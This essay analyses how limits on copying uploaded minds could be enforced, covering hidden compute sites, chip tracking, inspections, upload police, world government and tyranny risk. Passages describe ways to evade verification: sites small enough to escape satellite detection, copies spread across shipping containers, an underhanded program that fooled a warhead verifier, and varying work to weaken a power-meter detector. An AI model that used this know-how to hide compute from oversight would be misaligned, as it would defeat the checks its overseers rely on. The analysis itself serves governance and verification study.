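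## Who could enforce limits on copying?

A tax, licence or cap on copying restrains only people who can't evade it. An enforcer would have to find hidden copies, deal with states that profited from laxer rules, and stay under control itself. Success at one of these tasks would not guarantee the others. A police force that found every hidden copy in one country would not stop copying in the country next door, and a force strong enough to stop copying everywhere might be impossible to remove.

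### Hiding a million copies

Suppose a lineage hides 1,000 unlicensed copies and their number doubles every month. After ten months there would be 1,024,000, half of them made in the last month. An annual inspection could easily come too late. But every copy needs hardware and electricity, and a lineage that ran out of either would have to stop copying.

How soon that would happen depends on how much computing an upload needs, which nobody knows. More is known about how easily people can hide computers, because several groups have studied how governments might enforce international limits on AI. They often measure a site's computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. One H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as the average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues,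 2025), which sets out a draft treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s and the servers around them draw about 130 megawatts.

| Chips needed per upload | Chips for 1,000 copies | Chips for a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 |

If each upload needed 100 chips, the lineage could not reach a million copies, because the world has only about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses that figure, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, to work out how large a hidden site could be. It concludes that satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment unusually large for a building of its size. A site with 1,000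 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from one program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records don't help much with small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a container of 100 chips.

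If each upload needed one chip, the hidden lineage would reach 10,000 copies in a little over three months. A satellite might find them if they were all in one place. But uploads who do separate jobs don't have to be near each other, so the lineage could put them in 100 containers in 100 towns.

The lineage would still have to get the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips from the factory, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The draft treaty would also have governments collect several years of sales records and compare them with the computers that owners declared. Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own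 them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. At one chip per upload, the lineage would need almost all of that million by the tenth month.

These figures describe today's chips, and uploads may be a century away. In the generous case Hanson worked out, an upload thinks 260 times faster than a person and uses about 16 watts. The 100 kilowatts that now power one container would run 6,250 such uploads, which would do as much thinking in a year as 1.6 million people. Searching for large buildings would then be of little use. Chip factories might also be easier to hide by then, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become feasible once dangerous projects need fewer and simpler chips.

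### Telling a legal copy from an illegal one

Inspectors would also have to check the sites that owners declared, since the easiest place to run an illegal copy might be next to a legal one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can reveal AI training that an operator has hidden among ordinary use of a finished model. The meter works for training in which the chips move through each step together, and only varying the real work done at each step weakened the detector. But a licensed upload and an unlicensed one do the same kind of computing, so this kind of meter could not distinguish them.

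An inspector could check a site's total computing more easily than the number of copies it runs. If a site has licences for 1,000 uploads at normal speed but uses enough power for 2,000, either somebody is running extra copies or the licensed ones are running at double speed. The inspector can't tell which from a power meter. A law that limited total computing time would avoid this problem, because extra copies and double speed would both break the limit.

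Some illegal computers might be in rooms that inspectors never see. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest checking a data centre's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. They also suggest using infrared images and suppliers' records, but concede that inspectors would struggle to find a data centre under the sea or one with very good security. A state could power such a site without the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

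Secrets on this scale usually come out because somebody talks. If 10,000 human employees each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting an illegal site, the chance that nobody would report it would be about one in 22,000. Ten thousand copies of one loyal person might all make the same choice, so the site could stay secret however large it grew. Inspectors might learn more from the copies' clients and bankers, who would have no such loyalty. A hidden workforce has to earn money to pay for its machines, so a workforce of a million would leave many invoices.

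### The country next door

A state that found every hidden copy on its territory would still have competitors abroad. Bostrom argues that a single state can control the evolution of its own population, but that selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level" unless the state's rules also maximised its output. States that pursued only growth would outperform the others. The restrained states would then shrink in importance, disappear or drop their rules. They might drop them as soon as they foresaw this outcome, so competition could have its effects before it had been decided.

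Farming may have spread in this way. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same area of land. Farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and almost everyone ended up living in a way that few would have chosen.

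Uploads could let a small economy catch up with a large one much faster. Suppose a coalition with 99% of the world economy limits copying and doubles its output every two months, while a lax state with the other 1% allows unlimited copying and doubles its output every month. The lax state catches up in about 13 months. If the coalition grew by 3% a year and the lax state by 4%, catching up would take about 475 years, long enough for either side to change its policy many times.

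Shulman expects upload economies to double in perhaps weeks, and so thinks a growth advantage could quickly give one nation most of the world's economic and military power. Other nations might then abandon their own limits on copying. If they didn't, the leading nation might be strong enough to disarm them. Assadi cites the slower precedent of the industrial revolution, which raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar rise starting from 15%, roughly the current share of the United States or China, might take one country to 95%.

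### Does every state have to join?

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because a singleton has no outside competitors. It could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that included ways of enforcing itself. By this definition, any group of states that reliably made the others obey would be a singleton, so his conclusion is less demanding than it first sounds.

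Assadi describes three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among separate states, or a strong military advantage for defenders. If each has an even chance of coming about, given that the ones before it failed, there is a 12.5% chance that none of them will. To bring that below 1%, each of these chances would have to be almost 80%. Assadi doesn't propose particular probabilities, and says that a future nobody chose need not be a bad one.

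Separate states have sometimes coordinated well, as when they agreed to cut the use of CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer. Fishers in Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. Limits on copying would be harder to enforce this way, because a lineage's neighbours can't see how many copies it is running as easily as a fisher can see a boat in the wrong spot.

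A coalition could try to slow down a lax state instead of persuading it. In the example above, the lax state never catches up if the coalition can lengthen that state's doubling time from one month to two. If the coalition included the few countries that make advanced chips, it could refuse to sell any to the lax state, which would then have to smuggle chips or build its own factories. Either would take time. Trade sanctions would be harder to maintain, because upload labour crosses borders as data. A law firm in a country with strict rules could send a contract to uploads abroad and get it back a minute later, and the savings would tempt every member of the coalition.

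To deter cheating, Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed that countries signing environmental treaties deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. Assadi notes that this could work for other agreements too. But with growth this fast, a deposit would soon look small. A state that left the coalition in the example would be 64 times as rich after a year as if it had stayed, so it could write off a deposit worth a whole year's output.

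Some states would be hard to force to limit copying. Assadi observes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. A lax state with such weapons could refuse all inspections. But a small state that limited copying could also use them to survive among much richer neighbours. Similarly, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because for a long time no farmers had ships that could reach them.

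A state with secure borders could therefore keep its own rules, but its share of the world economy would shrink. Faster rivals would still take any unclaimed resources, and the state might have to do without imports once those rivals could outbid it for everything.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if nobody coordinated and a war for resources broke out. Each side would want both kind uploads and others as allies, so the war probably wouldn't set the kind uploads against the rest. If mind-scanning allowed people to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, some of the kind uploads would end up on the winning side, and their allies could never turn on them. The winners would then in effect be a singleton. Bostrom would rather create a singleton without a war, because a war would waste a great deal and might kill everyone.

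### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Two states that wanted to limit copying would each need proof that the other was limiting it too. Ordinary inspectors might take bribes or tell their own generals where the other state's missiles are. Shulman suggests using uploads instead. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different person. Both contribute copies to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside a program that protects the inspectors from tampering and whose code anyone can read.

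All members watch the same cameras and sensors, and each has a separate way to warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages are short and public, so no one can hide a code in them. After the visit, the inspectors go back to a state saved before it began. They can report that a military base contains no illegal copies without remembering anything else about the base, so a state has less to fear from letting them in.

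Two states could start this way and others could join them. Shulman thinks the arrangement might grow, without conquest, into a singleton made up of many groups.

The plan relies on both sides trusting a program, and the 2015 Underhanded C Contest gives reason for caution. Entrants try to write code that looks harmless to expert readers but misbehaves. That year's task, set with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was to write a program that checks whether an object is a real nuclear warhead. According to Assadi, the winning entry secretly changed how much data the program examined, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping the real ones.

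Resetting the inspectors also has a disadvantage. A trick that fooled them in January would fool them again in February, because they would not remember the first visit to compare it with the second. Someone outside the team would have to study the reports and update the saved state, and both governments would have to agree on each update.

### A police officer for every resident

The same methods would work within a country. Shulman points out that a government could copy a trusted officer billions of times and reset the copies often to keep them loyal. With perhaps one officer for every resident, the force could watch what each upload did all day and find illegal copies that no satellite or power meter would detect.

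If each resident had a full-time officer running at the same speed, the officers would take up half of the country's hardware. A single state would find it hard to maintain such a force for long, because a rival with no police could use all of its hardware for work. Spot checks that covered each resident for one hour in a hundred would need only about 1% of the hardware, and an illegal copy that ran for months would be unlikely to avoid every check.

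Somebody would also have to decide which officer to copy. If the police tested a thousand candidates and chose the one who reported the most violations, they might get an excellent detective or someone who accuses innocent people. The force would also be exempt from the limits it enforced. In a population of a billion with one officer for every ten residents, there would be 100 million copies of a single person, all with access to everyone else's homes. The force would have an incentive to keep finding threats if it could ask for more officers each time it found more.

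Using officers from several lineages would reduce this risk, because one honest lineage would be enough to raise the alarm. If each of three lineages had an independent 10% chance of being corruptible, the chance that all three were corruptible would be one in a thousand. But the chances might not be independent, since a ruler who chose all three lineages could choose them for obedience.

### Could anyone remove a bad world government?

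Shulman says police copies could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or "create an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". For the second possibility, he cites Caplan's book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat".

In a preview of the chapter, published on Econlib in 2005, Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes are most vulnerable when a leader must be replaced. Stalin's and Mao's successors, for instance, both relaxed their rule. A regime could try to protect itself by raising future leaders in isolation, but then it would fall behind freer countries. To keep up, it has to expose those leaders to outside ideas that may weaken their faith. Caplan concludes that the greatest dangers are technology that helps solve the succession problem and political movement towards world government.

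Uploading would be such a technology. A dictator could rule forever, or leave a saved copy of himself to take over. If he also controlled a singleton, he would have no freer countries to keep up with. Protecting a population from selection could therefore remove both weaknesses that Caplan thinks have brought such regimes down.

In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He said he had never lost a night's sleep over it, but he warned people who want the world to unite against other catastrophes that "unification itself is the greater threat". A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, agrees that a global tyranny could outlast any earlier one, since no rival could overthrow it or show its subjects a better way to live. Its author still guessed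 that, even if a world government formed, the chance of it becoming totalitarian within a century or two would be far below 50%.

A world government could be bad without being totalitarian. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving somewhere with better policies. Uploads could otherwise move more easily than anyone, by sending themselves over a cable in seconds. If the same copying rules applied everywhere, uploads could not escape them by moving, and there would be no other country whose results could show that the rules were too strict.

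According to *Stable totalitarianism*, a totalitarian regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then get rid of outside competition and resistance at home. An agency that enforced copying limits everywhere would already have done most of this, so a would-be tyrant would only have to capture the agency.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines how long institutions might last. Assadi draws on it to explain why a civilisation run by advanced AI might keep its values indefinitely. AI systems don't age or die, so they need not hand over power to successors who disagree with them. They could store complicated values digitally and correct any errors, whereas a written constitution loses some of its original meaning. If their goals drifted, someone could reset them. Uploads could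 preserve their values in much the same way, in a democracy or a tyranny.

It is far from certain that anything could last that long. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, a writer who believes that advanced AI could produce societies stable for billions of years admits that his discussion of the idea is "pretty hand-wavy". Assadi adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. One that did so for a million years before breaking up would have governed for only a tiny part of the time that life on Earth has left.

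### Too much control or too little

Carlsmith favours some limits on competition, but the methods of enforcing them alarm him. He compares them to the actions of Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. A government that limits copying does something similar when it stops new kinds of people from growing strong enough to compete.

He doubts that anyone could enforce such limits well. A government that tried would need to foresee new threats and prevent conflicts within itself. Selection also happens at many levels, among firms and ideas as well as lineages, and he asks whether the government would have to shut all of it down. People who favour more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, but they may get a much worse one. Even without tyranny, the government could behave like a guild that protects its members by keeping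 newcomers out, and growth and discovery might end.

In response to the worry about stagnation, Bostrom says that a singleton could leave people free to experiment, because it could step in later if an experiment turned out badly. This works only if the singleton notices the problem in time. If the number of copies of a new kind of upload doubled every month, the singleton would have to respond within months.

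Suppose unlimited competition would reduce the future's value by 20% on average, and a world enforcer would prevent that loss completely unless it became a permanent tyranny, in which case all of the future's value would be lost. The enforcer is then worth having only if the chance of tyranny is below 20%. Caplan's 5% estimate doesn't show that it is, because it allows for the possibility that nobody ever creates a world government. The chance would be higher if somebody did.

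Narrow limits might lower the risk. When a questioner suggested allowing all values except those of the "locusts", Carlsmith answered that it would help if only a small range of values turned out to be dangerous. An enforcer that only stopped people from stealing hardware, for example, would need less power over everyday life than one that decided how many copies each person could have. But it would let industrious, honest lineages outgrow everyone else, which some people would consider a failure.

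### Enforcing a law across light years

If a colony 100 light years away broke the rules, nobody at home would know for a century. Ships sent to stop it would take at least another century to arrive. Uploaded inspectors could travel by radio at the speed of light, but they would have to run on the colony's computers, where the suspects could tamper with them.

Bostrom suggests sending only colonists who fundamentally want to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require them to ensure that their descendants wanted the same. As technology improved, each generation would have to meet stricter tests, so that the risk of defection kept falling towards zero.

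A low but constant risk of defection would not be enough. If each colony had a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection among a million colonies would be about 63%. Suppose instead that with each generation the number of colonies doubled and the risk for each new colony fell by three-quarters. If the first colony had a one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting, the chance of any colony ever defecting would be at most one in 500. If the risk only halved with each generation, the growing number of colonies would cancel out the improvement, and a defection would eventually be almost certain.

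Nobody knows how to make a mind that keeps one desire for millions of years while it learns and changes in other ways. Bostrom admits that the task looks daunting but expects a civilisation that could settle galaxies to have very advanced technology. He adds that a singleton could put off most colonisation until it knew how to stay stable. Shulman likewise thinks that uploads would have to form a singleton before they spread into space, because forming one afterwards might be infeasible. During the delay, the singleton would have to stop every ship that tried to leave early.

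Even a singleton whose colonies all stayed loyal might meet an alien civilisation that had never agreed to its laws. Assadi credits Finnveden with pointing out that competition would then become a problem again.
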